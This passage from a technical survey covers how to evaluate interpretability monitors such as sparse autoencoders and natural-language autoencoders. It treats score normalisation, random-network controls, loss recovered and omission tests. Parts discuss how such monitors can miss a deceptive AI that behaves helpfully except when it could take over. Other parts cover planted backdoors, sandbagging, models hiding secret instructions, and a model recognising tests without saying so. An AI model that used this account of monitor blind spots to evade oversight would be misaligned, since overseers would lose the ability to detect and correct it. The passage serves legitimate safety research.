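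This correction suits any score that is above zero at chance. FVE doesn't need it, because always outputting the mean scores 0. Shuffling the pairs is still a useful check on the calculation. If an evaluator pairs each activation with a perfect reconstruction of a different one, FVE should be near −1, because the squared distance between two independent activations is on average twice the variance. A monitor whose output hardly depends on its input scores close to 0 with or without shuffling.

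A ceiling matters when no monitor could reach 100%. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, trained SAEs on the average activation of a passage of 32 to 512 tokens. One SAE rebuilt that average. Another had to predict the average of the neighbouring passage, which it never saw. Much of what a neighbouring passage contains is unpredictable, so a low FVE on the second task could reflect either a poor SAE or a hard task. The researchers therefore divide by the score of a reference predictor with the same inputs and targets:

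reference-normalised FVE = FVE of the SAE / FVE of the reference

The reference for the neighbouring passage was a dense predictor, a network with no limit on how many of its entries can be active. If this predictor reached an FVE of 0.4 and the SAE reached 0.3, the normalised score would be 75%.

For ordinary reconstruction, the reference is a perfect copy with an FVE of 1, so dividing by it leaves the score unchanged. The 93.8% that Wang and colleagues report for reconstructing a passage's own average is therefore a plain FVE. It isn't comparable with an SAE's score on single tokens, because averaging changes the variance the SAE has to explain.

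A weak reference can inflate a monitor's score. If the dense predictor in the example were badly trained and reached an FVE of only 0.3, the same SAE would score 100%. Evaluators should therefore publish the reference's FVE next to the ratio. Together, the two figures also help to explain why a monitor falls short. A low reference FVE suggests that the input lacks the information, as in a storage gap, while a low ratio suggests that the monitor fails to extract information that is there, as in a readout gap.

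Floors and ceilings fit into one formula:

normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Dingeto's version sets the ceiling at 1, and the version of Wang and colleagues sets the floor at 0.

### Running the tool on a network that has learned nothing

A normalised score can still be high when a tool has found nothing the model learned, because text has its own structure and the tool can pick up that structure from the activations.

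In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on randomised copies of it. One copy had the model's weights from before training. Two others had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, but one of these kept the trained matrices that convert tokens to vectors and back. As a further control, they fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of every token, so that no word had a consistent representation.

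They scored 100 features from each SAE automatically. A language model read passages where a feature was active and wrote a description of the feature. The scoring model then read other passages with marked tokens and used the description to judge whether the marks correctly showed where the feature was active.

In the largest model, scores for the trained network and the randomised copies overlapped, and only the noise control scored close to chance. Explained variance was broadly similar for the trained and randomised networks. The descriptions separated trained from randomised networks better in the smallest models, and earlier researchers had found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

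Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks preserve sparse structure already present in language. Suppose a token's input vector is x = Dz, where z is a list of mostly zeros and D holds the corresponding directions. Multiplying x by any weight matrix W gives (WD)z, which is the same sparse list with new directions. An SAE can then recover parts of the input even from an untrained network. In one randomised copy, a feature responded to the word "small", and the language model described it as relating to size. That description is easy to write and mostly right, but it only identifies which word was in the input.

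The features did differ in a way the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activity was spread across tokens. In the trained network, features in later layers responded to a wider variety of tokens, and some still had accurate descriptions. Features in the randomised copies tended to respond to only one or a few tokens at every depth. The researchers treat this measure as a rough indicator of abstraction rather than a finished test.

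Massive activations complicate the comparison of explained variance between trained and untrained networks. A dominant first principal component that is easy to reconstruct appears only with training, so it raises a trained network's total fraction of variance explained (FVE) for reasons unrelated to content. Comparing content FVE would be a stricter test and could shrink the trained network's lead.

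A second control keeps the trained model and randomises part of the SAE. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built three such baselines:

- **Frozen decoder.** The feature directions stay at their random starting values.
- **Frozen encoder.** The weights that decide which inputs activate a feature stay random, apart from a learned threshold.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The feature directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value.

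On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, the baselines came close to fully trained SAEs. They scored 0.87 against the SAEs' 0.90 for the quality of automated descriptions, 0.69 against 0.72 for finding known concepts in a few features, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing one fact without disturbing others. They explained 0.79 of the variance, against 0.85 for the SAEs.

The soft-frozen baseline is weaker evidence than the fully frozen ones about whether learning is necessary, because its directions can still learn. Each can turn by up to 37° from its random starting point (a cosine similarity of 0.8), which leaves a lot of room to learn in a space of thousands of dimensions. The baseline's good results show that an SAE can score well while staying near its starting point, but not that learning is unnecessary.

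An evaluator can't simply repeat the random-network control with an NLA, because an NLA built from copies of a random network couldn't write English. The evaluator could instead train copies of the trained model to describe a random network's activations. The score would then measure how well the NLA can do by recovering the input text alone.

### Agreement between training runs

If a feature reflects something in the model, a second SAE trained on the same activations should find it too. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions almost never reach a cosine of 0.7, so a match at that level is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Delisle and Tan cite a study by Paulo and Belrose in which only about 30% of features recurred between SAEs trained on Llama-3-8B with different seeds.

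A later study by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction. Individual unstable features often did not recur between runs, but together they spanned largely the same subspace each time. An overseer may therefore be able to trust that an SAE covers a region of activation space, even when its individual features in that region are arbitrary.

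Agreement depends heavily on the training objective. On GPT-2, Delisle and Tan added a penalty on the total strength of the active features, which discourages building PC1 from features that partly cancel. The proportion of the 50 most important features that were shared rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and content error changed by less than 1%.

With a much stronger penalty, SAEs on Pythia-1.4B agreed on 93% of all their features, but they used only about eight entries per token and left more than half of the content variance unexplained. High agreement is therefore good evidence only alongside a content score.

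Reconstruction also stops improving long before the features settle. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on 5, 25 and 50 million activations and compared them with versions trained on 500 million. By 25 million, the SAEs generally preserved the model's predictions almost as well as the full versions did. For individual features, the researchers required both the encoder and the decoder to pick out the same partner in the full SAE, each with a cosine above 0.7. These are the results for two SAE designs on Gemma-2-2B:

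| Training activations | Features matched, BatchTopK | Features matched, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

Looser matching can pair dissimilar features. With 5 million activations, matching the BatchTopK SAE's features by encoder and by decoder gave the same partner for 67% of them, but the two features in most of these pairs pointed in noticeably different directions. In one moderately similar pair from the ReLU SAEs, one feature's automated description concerned medical topics and the other's concerned mathematical expressions and code.

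Even the strict figures may be too high. Two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues give as examples have the same index in both dictionaries. That would be very unlikely unless the SAEs started from the same random weights. If they did, some of the agreement comes from the shared starting point, and SAEs with different seeds would probably agree less.

### What a score has to beat

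A score should count as evidence about what a model has learned only if it clearly exceeds the same tool's score on a randomised copy of that model, at the same layer and on the same text. If the tool has learned parts of its own, as an SAE does, its score should also exceed that of a version with those parts frozen at random values. Claims about individual features must also hold across training seeds.

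The margin needed depends on the noise. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which studies models deliberately trained to have hidden quirks, sets its threshold from control scores. The researchers applied the judge for one quirk to models with a different quirk, fitted a curve to the resulting scores, and accepted a finding only if it scored above the curve's 95th percentile. However, each threshold rested on just seven control scores, and some thresholds were above every control while others were below several. A reliable threshold needs more controls, which takes a lot of compute if each one requires training another NLA.

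Checking scores on fresh samples of text takes less work. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) scores individual weights in networks trained to have few non-zero weights, and compares them with weights in ordinary dense networks. When the researchers resampled the text, 85–90% of the variation in scores persisted in the sparse networks, but barely half persisted in a pretrained dense network. In a single test on held-out text, a few percent of the dense networks' weights had appeared interpretable, but almost none still did after repeated resampling.

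Some benchmark scores may be too unreliable for any margin to mean much. Chanin, in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reran the tests in SAEBench on the same SAE with different seeds and checked them against synthetic SAEs whose true features were known. Chanin concludes that researchers should stop using two of the tests, Targeted Probe Perturbation and Spurious Correlation Removal. Ghosh and colleagues had found that Targeted Probe Perturbation scores hardly changed between 5 million and 500 million training activations. They took this to mean that the ability the test measures needs little data, but an uninformative test would give the same result.

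Defenders of SAEs accept the random-network results but dispute their implications. According to one commenter's summary in the online discussion *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, the interpretability researchers Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks attribute the results partly to the automated pipeline that writes and scores the descriptions. This explanation is plausible because the pipeline gives high scores to features that respond to a single word, but it also means that the pipeline's scores can't validate SAEs trained on real models.

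Heap and colleagues note that an SAE that finds the input's structure in a random network may be describing that network accurately. They claim only that average description scores can't establish that SAEs find what trained models learn, not that SAEs miss it.

SAE designs also differ more than the main results suggest. In Korznikov and colleagues' earlier test with 3,200 random directions, most designs recovered few of the true features. One design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of them when all were equally common, but only 43% when some were much rarer than others. Concealed goals are probably among the rare features, so TopK's performance supports SAEs in general more than it supports their use as monitors.

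The random-network control does not work for loss recovered. A random network predicts text badly whichever activations it uses, so it has no performance to preserve.

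## Testing whether the unexplained part affects behaviour

A fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.8 does not show whether the model uses the unexplained 20%. Later layers may not use it, or it may contain the information that determines the answer. An evaluator can test this by removing the unexplained part while the model runs and measuring how much the model's behaviour changes.

### Running the model on the monitor's reconstruction

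The usual procedure is a substitution test, which needs three runs of the model on the same text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a typical version:

1. Run the model unchanged and record its loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.
2. Run it again, but replace each activation h at the monitor's layer with the reconstruction ĥ. The later layers then compute from ĥ.
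3. Run it a third time with zeros in place of each activation, so that the later layers receive no information about the text.

The test text was 1,000 passages of 128 tokens that had played no part in training the SAE. The three losses give the loss recovered:

loss recovered = (L_ablated − L_substituted) / (L_ablated − L_original)

A score of 1 means that the substitution did no damage, and 0 means that the reconstruction did as much damage as the uninformative vector. The score can also fall outside this range, for example below 0 when the reconstruction does more damage than the uninformative vector.

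Zeros are only one choice for the third run. Barez and colleagues also list the average activation and random noise with the same statistics as the layer. The choice can change the score a great deal. Suppose a model's loss is 2.00 normally and 2.10 with the monitor's reconstruction:

| Baseline | Loss with the baseline | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average activation | 4.00 | (4.00 − 2.10) / (4.00 − 2.00) | 95% |
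| Zeros | 12.00 | (12.00 − 2.10) / (12.00 − 2.00) | 99% |

Both rows describe the same monitor. A useless monitor that always output the average activation would score 0% against the first baseline but 80% against the second.

Both baselines were still in use in 2026. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and the benchmark paper *SAEBench* (2025) use zeros, while *SharedSAE* (2026) uses the average. Evaluators should publish all the raw losses so that readers can convert one score to the other. In the example, 1% is unrecovered against zeros. Multiplying that by the ratio of the two gaps, 10.00/2.00, gives 5% unrecovered against the average.

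Even the average activation can be too easy to beat as a baseline in models with massive activations. Fixing only the dominant direction at its average value badly damages Qwen-2.5-7B's predictions, so a monitor that rebuilt that direction and little else might recover much of the loss. A stricter baseline would leave the dominant direction intact and average out only the content variance.

Loss can also miss changes in the model's predictions, because it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If the substitution makes some tokens easier to predict and others harder, the changes can cancel in the average. *SharedSAE* therefore also reports the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's full list of next-token probabilities before and after the substitution. KL divergence is never negative, so changes at different positions cannot cancel.

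### Converting lost performance into training compute

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for a more meaningful scale in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024). They trained an SAE with 16 million directions on GPT-4's activations. It recovered 98.2% of the loss, compared with replacing the activations with zeros. But with the SAE's reconstruction in place, GPT-4's loss only matched that of a similar model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

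These two figures are compatible because loss falls very slowly as training compute grows. Suppose, for illustration, that loss is proportional to compute^(−0.05). Training with a tenth of the compute would then raise a loss of 2.00 to about 2.24, which still counts as 97.6% recovered if zeros give a loss of 12.00. On the same assumption, the monitor in the earlier example, which had a loss of 2.10, would match a model trained with about 38% of the compute. Its score is therefore 99%, 95% or 38%, depending on the scale.

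The compute scale conveys the size of the damage better, but few outsiders can use it because it requires the losses of similar models trained with different amounts of compute. In *Lucius Bushnaq's shortform*, a collection of online notes, Bushnaq found most published scores hard to convert to this scale. Bushnaq knew of no better result than OpenAI's and guessed that most SAEs would reach 1–10% or less. A figure of 10% means only that the altered GPT-4 has the same average loss as a weaker model. The two may make their mistakes in quite different places.

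Gao and colleagues also found that loss and reconstruction error followed a smooth curve when they varied only the dictionary size. But at the same reconstruction error, SAEs that kept a fixed number of entries active did less damage to GPT-2's predictions than other designs. The relationship also failed to hold when the researchers changed the number of active entries after training. Two monitors with the same FVE can therefore differ in how well they preserve the model's behaviour.

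### Substituting written explanations

An SAE reconstructs an activation from its numerical entries, but an overseer usually reads the labels that people or models have written for its directions. EleutherAI tested whether the labels alone could keep a model working. A language model read each label and a passage of text, then predicted which directions were active and how strongly. The SAE's decoder turned these predictions into an activation. In preliminary experiments, replacing the whole encoder with these predictions almost completely destroyed the model's performance.

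To find out why, EleutherAI split the task into three parts and tested them on Gemma 2 9B. They used an SAE with about 131,000 directions, of which around 50 are active at a time.

- **Finding the active directions.** Llama 3.1 8B identified 42% of them from the labels, and the larger Llama 3.1 70B identified 44%. Telling the smaller model how well each label had done in earlier tests raised its share to 58%.
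- **Rejecting the inactive ones.** The predictions were right about 90% of the time. With 131,000 directions, that still leaves about 13,000 false positives, which swamp the 50 real entries. EleutherAI estimates that accuracy would have to reach 99.9–99.99%.
- **Predicting the strength.** Ratings from 0 to 9 had a correlation of only 0.1–0.2 with the true values.

Some errors mattered more than others. Keeping only the strongest 20% of the active entries gave a KL divergence of the same order of magnitude as keeping all of them, whereas a random selection had to include most of the entries to achieve this. The labels worked best for strongly active directions, so the model could still write coherent text when it received the correct strengths and the predictions only had to identify which directions were active.

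Stronger models would probably write and apply better labels today. But increasing the model size from 8 to 70 billion parameters gained only two percentage points, which suggests that the labels lacked information. A high loss-recovered score for an SAE therefore applies to its numerical feature activations, and someone who reads only the labels has a much less complete monitor.

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) avoid part of this problem, because their training rewards text from which the reconstructor can rebuild the activation. An evaluator can run the substitution test on an NLA by inserting the rebuilt vector. If the NLA works on unit-length activations, the evaluator must first restore the original length. Because that length comes from the model rather than the description, the score will slightly overstate how complete the description is.

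### Intervening on one part of an activation

The substitution test removes the whole unexplained part at once. To learn what a particular part does, researchers have to change that part alone and watch the output. Correlations between a part's activity and the behaviour can be misleading, because a property can be readable from a model's activity even if the model doesn't use it. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* cites a proof that a simple readout from suitable random one-layer networks can detect whether any two inputs are both present, although the networks were not trained to compute this.

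In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) prove a more general limit. Natural text can be used to learn how a model's output responds only along the directions in which its activations naturally vary. If an intervention pushes the activation in some other direction, no statistic computed from ordinary activations and outputs can determine the effect without further assumptions.

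Guo and colleagues give an example using Gemma 2 9B and the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". A method based on correlations ranked one SAE feature first and another 23rd. Deleting the top feature barely changed the probability of "Turkish", but deleting the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They chose this case after seeing the results, so it is only an illustration. Across four pairs of models and SAEs, however, a fitted probe correctly predicted whether deleting a feature would raise or lower the output in only 17–35% of cases, while predictions from the model's gradients were right in 91–97%. The probe's accuracy is probably low in part because some features are active only at earlier positions, and a probe that reads the final position predicts no effect for them.

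### The J-space experiment

The J-space component, the part of an activation that a few Jacobian lens (J-lens) directions can rebuild, is the clearest case of a small component with a large effect. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* reports that it never accounts for more than 10% of activation variance beyond what the same number of random directions would explain. The researchers tested whether this component or the larger remainder controls what Claude Sonnet 4.5 can report.

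They first built a vector for each concept by recording the activation just before the model answered the prompt "Tell me about {concept}" and subtracting the average activation for 100 other concepts. The J-space component, fitted with 16 J-lens directions, held a median of 6–7% of each vector's variance, and the remainder held about 93%.

Next, they asked the model to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and name it in one word. While the model processed the prompt, they swapped the vector for its chosen item with the vector for another item in the category, using either the J-space component or the remainder. They scaled every change to the same size and counted how often the new item was among the model's five most likely outputs.

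| Part exchanged | New item in the top five |
|---|---|
| The J-lens directions for the two words | 88% |
| J-space component of the concept vectors | 59% |
| Remainder of the concept vectors | 5% |
| Remainder, with the J-lens coordinates clamped | 0% |

The last row controls for an indirect route. Later layers might detect the new concept in the remainder and write it into the J-space, which would then produce the report. To block this, the researchers clamped the relevant J-lens coordinates, holding them at their values from the unmodified run at every position and layer. The remainder then had no effect.

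A second experiment gave a similar result. The researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations, and asked what it noticed. Adding a concept's J-space component produced a report of that concept nearly as often as adding the J-lens direction. Adding the remainder produced few reports, even at several times the strength, and almost none under the clamp.

A monitor that reconstructed only the remainder would explain about 93% of the variance of these concept vectors but miss almost everything that determines what the model reports. This is strong evidence against using variance to measure importance, but three details limit what else we can conclude from it.

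The experiment scaled the parts to the same size. A component with 6–7% of the variance is naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so this gave it an advantage of roughly four to one. The J-lens is also defined by its effect on output words, so it should have some advantage in tests of verbal report. In the last few layers, J-lens coordinates nearly coincide with the scores for the output words. If the clamp covered those layers, it would have kept the new word out of the output regardless of the route the concept took.

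A further experiment avoids most of these problems because it changes an intermediate step rather than the answer. The researchers used 90 questions that depend on an unstated fact, such as which country a clue refers to. They built a probe for each intermediate concept from prompts that imply it in different ways. They then split each probe into a J-space component, which held roughly 10–15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the model's top answer to the one that fitted the new concept in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the J-lens directions (60%). Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, but in only 6% when the researchers clamped the J-space coordinates of the intermediate concept. The remainder therefore matters more for silent reasoning than for verbal report, but most of its effect still passes through the J-space.

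### What runs outside the J-space

These results concern what the model can report and reason about flexibly, but much of its other processing runs outside the J-space. In one test, the model read Spanish passages, and the researchers swapped the J-lens directions for "Spanish" and "French". When asked to name the language, the model answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected inserted French sentences.

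In another test, the model continued text with lines of a fixed width. It broke lines at about the right column, although no numbers appeared in the J-lens, and changing the J-lens coordinates for the line length did not affect the breaks. When the model was asked how long a line was, the number appeared in the J-lens, and the same change altered its answer.

The researchers call such processing automatic. This matters to an overseer because harmful behaviour can occur without flexible reasoning. A model that has learned to routinely insert a flaw into certain kinds of code might do so without the intention ever passing through the J-space. The model also depends less on the J-space when it writes out its reasoning. Deleting the J-space's most active contents reduced performance on arithmetic word problems much less when the model could write out the steps than when it had to answer directly.

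Some failures may come from the lens. When the researchers exchanged countries, months, animals and number words in 16 kinds of question, 76 of 192 exchanges produced the expected answer, and 101 did at double strength. The exchanges worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may process small numbers outside the J-space, or represent them in directions that differ from the J-lens directions for number words.

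### Randomising everything outside a circuit

Researchers often explain a behaviour with a circuit, a set of connected parts of the model, such as attention heads, MLP blocks or individual features, that they believe produces it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a book on deep learning theory, defines a completeness test for such explanations. The evaluator chooses a measure of the behaviour, replaces every variable outside the circuit with a sample from a baseline distribution, and checks whether the measure stays about the same. The samples usually come from running the same model on other inputs. This removes information specific to the current input but keeps the values in a realistic range, which setting them to zero would not.

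Barez and colleagues express the result as a sufficiency score, and pair it with a necessity score for the opposite test, in which the evaluator replaces the circuit and leaves everything else alone:

sufficiency = performance with everything outside the circuit replaced / original performance

necessity = 1 − (performance with the circuit replaced / original performance)

Suppose we measure performance as the margin by which the model scores the right answer above a wrong one, and this margin is normally 4.0. If replacing everything outside the circuit leaves a margin of 3.0, sufficiency is 75%. If the margin falls to 2.8 when we replace the circuit instead, necessity is only 30%. The circuit can produce most of the behaviour alone, but the model can also produce most of it without the circuit, so there must be another route. A monitor that tracked only this circuit would miss the behaviour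 whenever the model used the other route.

Such redundancy is common. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once. They recommend comparing each score with that of a random set of components of the same size. They also suggest reporting coverage, the share of prompts on which replacing the circuit has more than some minimum effect, because the average can be good even when the circuit does nothing on some prompts.

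Causal scrubbing is a more demanding version of the test. The researcher states not only which parts matter but also what each part computes, and therefore which inputs should give it an equivalent value. If a part is said to detect only whether a sentence is a question, its activation on one question should be interchangeable with its activation on any other. The evaluator swaps these activations and checks whether the behaviour persists. This can expose an explanation that identifies the right parts but misdescribes what they compute.

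An explanation that passes any of these tests may not be the only one that does, and it may preserve one measure of behaviour but fail on others. Zhao warns in particular against making a circuit as small as possible, since a part that seems redundant on average may matter on rare inputs. For safety, leaving out such a part can be worse than keeping a few unnecessary ones. Zhao therefore recommends repeating the test on groups of prompts designed to bring out alternative mechanisms.

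### Finding input changes that an SAE barely registers

An evaluator can also look for blind spots without an explanation to test, by making a small change to the input that ought to matter and measuring whether the monitor responds. *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders* (Balogh, 2026) gives the example of two versions of a clinical record, one saying that a patient received 3 doses and the other 8. If the SAE's entries are almost the same for both, the monitor can barely distinguish them.

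For each pair of inputs, with z for the SAE's list of entries, Balogh defines the response as

D = ‖z_changed − z_original‖ / (‖z_original‖ + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A response of 0 means that the entries did not change at all. Two figures summarise the responses over many pairs. The lower tail is the mean of the smallest fifth of the responses, so it measures the worst blind spots directly. The Gini coefficient measures how uneven the responses are:

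V = Σ_i Σ_j |D_i − D_j| / (2 K² D̄)

where K is the number of pairs and D̄ is the mean response. If four responses are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, V is 0.5, and if all four are equal, it is 0. Because multiplying every response by the same number leaves V unchanged, an SAE that responds weakly to everything can have a perfect V. The two figures therefore belong together.

Balogh tested six kinds of change, with 50 sentence pairs each: substitutions of meaning, typing errors, negation, synonyms, changed numbers and altered word order. The SAEs had 4,096 directions and read activations from GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 3B. Adding V to the training objective, so that training penalised uneven responses, had these effects:

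| Model | Change in lower tail | Change in Gini coefficient | Change in reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | +0.056 | −0.29 | 0.0000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.130 | −0.23 | −0.0004 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | +0.132 | −0.24 | +0.0006 |

The relative reconstruction error on ordinary web text hardly changed, even though the SAEs responded differently to the altered inputs. Reconstruction scores therefore could not have revealed the weak responses. The weakest responses also became stronger for kinds of change that training had not included, and for pairs of radiology sentences. Two other training objectives left the responses about the same as in the standard SAE.

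However, a weak response from the SAE is sometimes correct. If the model's own activation hardly changes when a synonym replaces a word, the SAE should hardly respond either, and training it to respond evenly to every change could make it oversensitive to trivial ones. D does not adjust for how far the activation moved. Dividing D by the relative change in the activation would separate the SAE's failures from the model's. The SAEs were also small, and Balogh treats the effect on practical tasks as a separate question.

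The substitution test can show whether a blind spot affects behaviour. The evaluator runs the model on both sentences, replacing its activations with the SAE's reconstruction, and asks how many doses the patient received. If the original model answers 3 and 8 but the altered model gives the same answer for both, the SAE has lost information that the model uses. This error would barely change the average loss over ordinary text, because few tokens depend on the number of doses.

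### A model that behaves well except when it matters

The online commenter vojtakovarik, in *vojtakovarik's shortform*, raises a more basic objection to measuring explanations by the share of loss they account for. A highly capable AI whose goals conflict with those of its developers might act as a helpful assistant except when it could take over the world. The explanation "this system behaves like a helpful assistant" would then account for 100% of the loss on any test that contains no such opportunity, but it would fail to predict what the AI does when it has one. vojtakovarik argues that, because nobody can list the dangerous inputs in advance, the score could rule out such a system only if it were 100% on all possible inputs.

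The objection does not apply to developers who deploy the explanation in place of the original system, because a model that always runs on the monitor's reconstruction cannot act on information that the reconstruction lacks. However, few developers would accept performance losses as large as those described above.

One reply is that researchers rarely use the score as a direct test for danger. They use it to check an account of the model's internal workings, and a correct account of this AI would include the part that detects an opportunity to take over. "It behaves like a helpful assistant" describes only outputs, so it gives researchers no internal parts to test. A commenter in the same discussion adds that anyone who could explain 99.9% of the loss in terms people understand, and confirm the explanation with a test such as causal scrubbing, would probably understand nearly everything interesting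 the model learned in training. In the usual accounts of deceptive AI, the system reasons about its deception on a fairly large share of inputs, so the explanation should include the machinery for deception even if the system never acts on it during the test.

The same commenter concedes that the missing 0.1% could be the part that matters, or that the dangerous behaviour could have entered the model another way, such as through a planted backdoor. In response to the discussion, vojtakovarik narrowed the claim that the score is a bad metric to the claim that it "isn't enough to get guarantees".

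The reply is stronger the more often a deceptive model thinks about its deception. The NLA evidence that Claude often recognised tests without mentioning them suggests that some safety-relevant thoughts occur even when the model does nothing harmful. But a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered would leave no such traces, and any evaluation can miss behaviours too rare to appear in the number of inputs it tests.

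The reply also depends on people understanding the explanation, which loss recovered does not measure. Copying the activation unchanged would recover 100% of the loss and explain nothing. Similarly, Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active entry per token could rebuild every activation perfectly without revealing any structure. A perfect reconstruction would also pass a hidden intention to the later layers, so the model would still deceive people while the score remained perfect.

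Another reply in the discussion turns the objection into a method called mechanistic anomaly detection. Developers establish an explanation of the model's behaviour on inputs they trust, then check whether it still holds for each new input during use. If the AI stops acting like a helpful assistant, the explanation fails on that input and the system raises an alarm. This works only if the explanation doesn't cover the hidden behaviour, so an almost perfect reconstruction would be useless for this method. The alarm must also come before the harmful action takes effect, and developers need a way to distinguish dangerous novelty from the harmless novelty that occurs every day in any widely used model.

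## Testing for information the monitor fails to report

A model can keep working when a monitor's reconstruction replaces its original activation, even if the text, labels or answers an overseer reads omit a crucial fact. To find such omissions, evaluators need facts they know the activation contains.

### Counting omissions against a probe

The test takes four steps:

1. Collect texts that contain known facts, such as the price of an item for sale, and vary the facts from text to text.
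2. Fit a new linear probe for each fact on some of the activations and measure its accuracy on the rest.
3. Run the monitor on the same held-out activations and count how often it states the fact correctly.
4. Correct both figures for guessing and compare them.

The correction is the same normalisation as before, with the chance rate as the floor and 1 as the ceiling.

Suppose a fact has four equally common values, so guessing is right 25% of the time. If the probe is right 70% of the time and the monitor 40%, their scores corrected for guessing are 60% and 20%. The difference of 40 points is a readout gap, because the probe shows that the information was available. The remaining 40 points, which the probe missed, may be a storage gap. A better probe might recover some of them, which would make the readout gap larger.

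In Dingeto's synthetic marketplace, a linear probe decoded some slots 55–72% of the time, while the NLA reported them correctly 15–26% of the time. The NLA therefore reported between a fifth and a half of what the probe could decode. For slots after the reading position, linear predictors decoded nothing, so the whole loss there was a storage gap. On a fully decodable slot, the NLA's accuracy ranged from 44% to 96% across training seeds, so a single trained NLA is a poor guide to how well the method works.

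The public NLA for Qwen-2.5-7B seems to have the other problem, a storage gap. On web text, probes reached a corrected accuracy of only about 6% for specific facts and 18% for the general topic. Dingeto concludes that most of the specifics are missing from the activation. This conclusion is less certain than the synthetic result, because the model's output head picks up such specifics when it predicts the next token. Averaging activations over many positions raised the topic score to about 50%, which suggests that part of the storage gap comes from reading one position at a time.

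Making content easier to decode from a model's internal states does not guarantee that an NLA will state it correctly. Dingeto's method RECAP trains linear predictors together with the model under study so that chosen content stays easy to decode. In the synthetic texts, new NLAs stated that content correctly almost every time. In Pythia-160M, new probes detected the chosen words with an AUROC of at least 0.95, but a new NLA stated the content correctly only 44–46% of the time, up from nearly zero without RECAP.

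The same experiments show why the probe must be independent of the training. When the targets were 512 rare words, the predictors got a low error by always answering "absent". Only a fresh probe showed that the words had not become decodable.

A probe can also set too high a standard, since it may read information that the model never uses. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) checks for this by applying the model's own output head to the activation instead of a trained classifier. In a test of sentence structure, a probe on a 14-billion-parameter model scored 1.000, while the output head and the model's behaviour both scored 0.792. A monitor that matched the output head would have a readout gap of about 0.21 against the probe, although the model's answers showed no sign that it used the extra information. Evaluators should still record the gap, because information the model doesn't use in one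 task may matter in another.

### Tests that rely on known answers

Fitting a probe for every fact is laborious, so developers often test for content that the activation very probably holds, without using a probe to confirm it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this in five tests of their Claude NLAs. These included a classification task, a test involving hints in the model's reasoning, and a test about sandbagging, where a model deliberately answers badly, in this case for safety reasons. Scores on all five tests improved during training, but sometimes only slightly. For example, the NLA for Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on the classification task.

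The researchers offer three possible reasons for such small gains: the activation may lack the information, the test may be noisy, or the information may be hard to put into words even for a perfect verbaliser. A probe on the same activations would help to distinguish between these. If the probe also scored 86%, further training of the NLA would probably be wasted.

Within each training run, better reconstruction went with better scores on these five tests. Across models, the NLA for Opus 4.6 did best on four of the five despite having the lowest FVE. This doesn't show that reconstruction is unimportant, because the researchers chose the training settings and budget separately for each model, and the models themselves differ. For instance, Opus 4.6 may represent the tested content more clearly, which would help even a worse NLA report it.

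The researchers also point out that a language model given the original text would probably do well on all five tests. So although the tests are useful for comparing NLAs, they do not show that an NLA reveals more than the text does.

The test is harder when the secret never appears in the text. Besides their secret-word task, Karvonen and colleagues tested activation oracles on models that followed encoded instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered 59% of these instructions, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. Its success depended on which activations it received. For the secret word, activations from a single token worked better than those from the full sequence. For a model that concealed what it knew about the user's gender, short selected sequences worked better. An oracle that seems to omit information may therefore report it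 when the evaluator supplies activations from a different position.

The wording of the question also affects the results. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues turned their NLAs into activation oracles, simply rewording the question raised or lowered scores by up to 10%. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared ways of questioning four oracles on the secret-word task. All four were more accurate when they scored each word on a list of candidates than when they answered freely. So some omissions arise when the oracle has to produce the answer unaided, but an auditor can offer a list only if they know the possible answers.

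Where no list exists, agreement across 20 sampled answers was the best-calibrated sign that an answer was correct. The oracle's own numerical confidence ratings gave no useful signal, so a confident answer is not evidence that the answer is complete.

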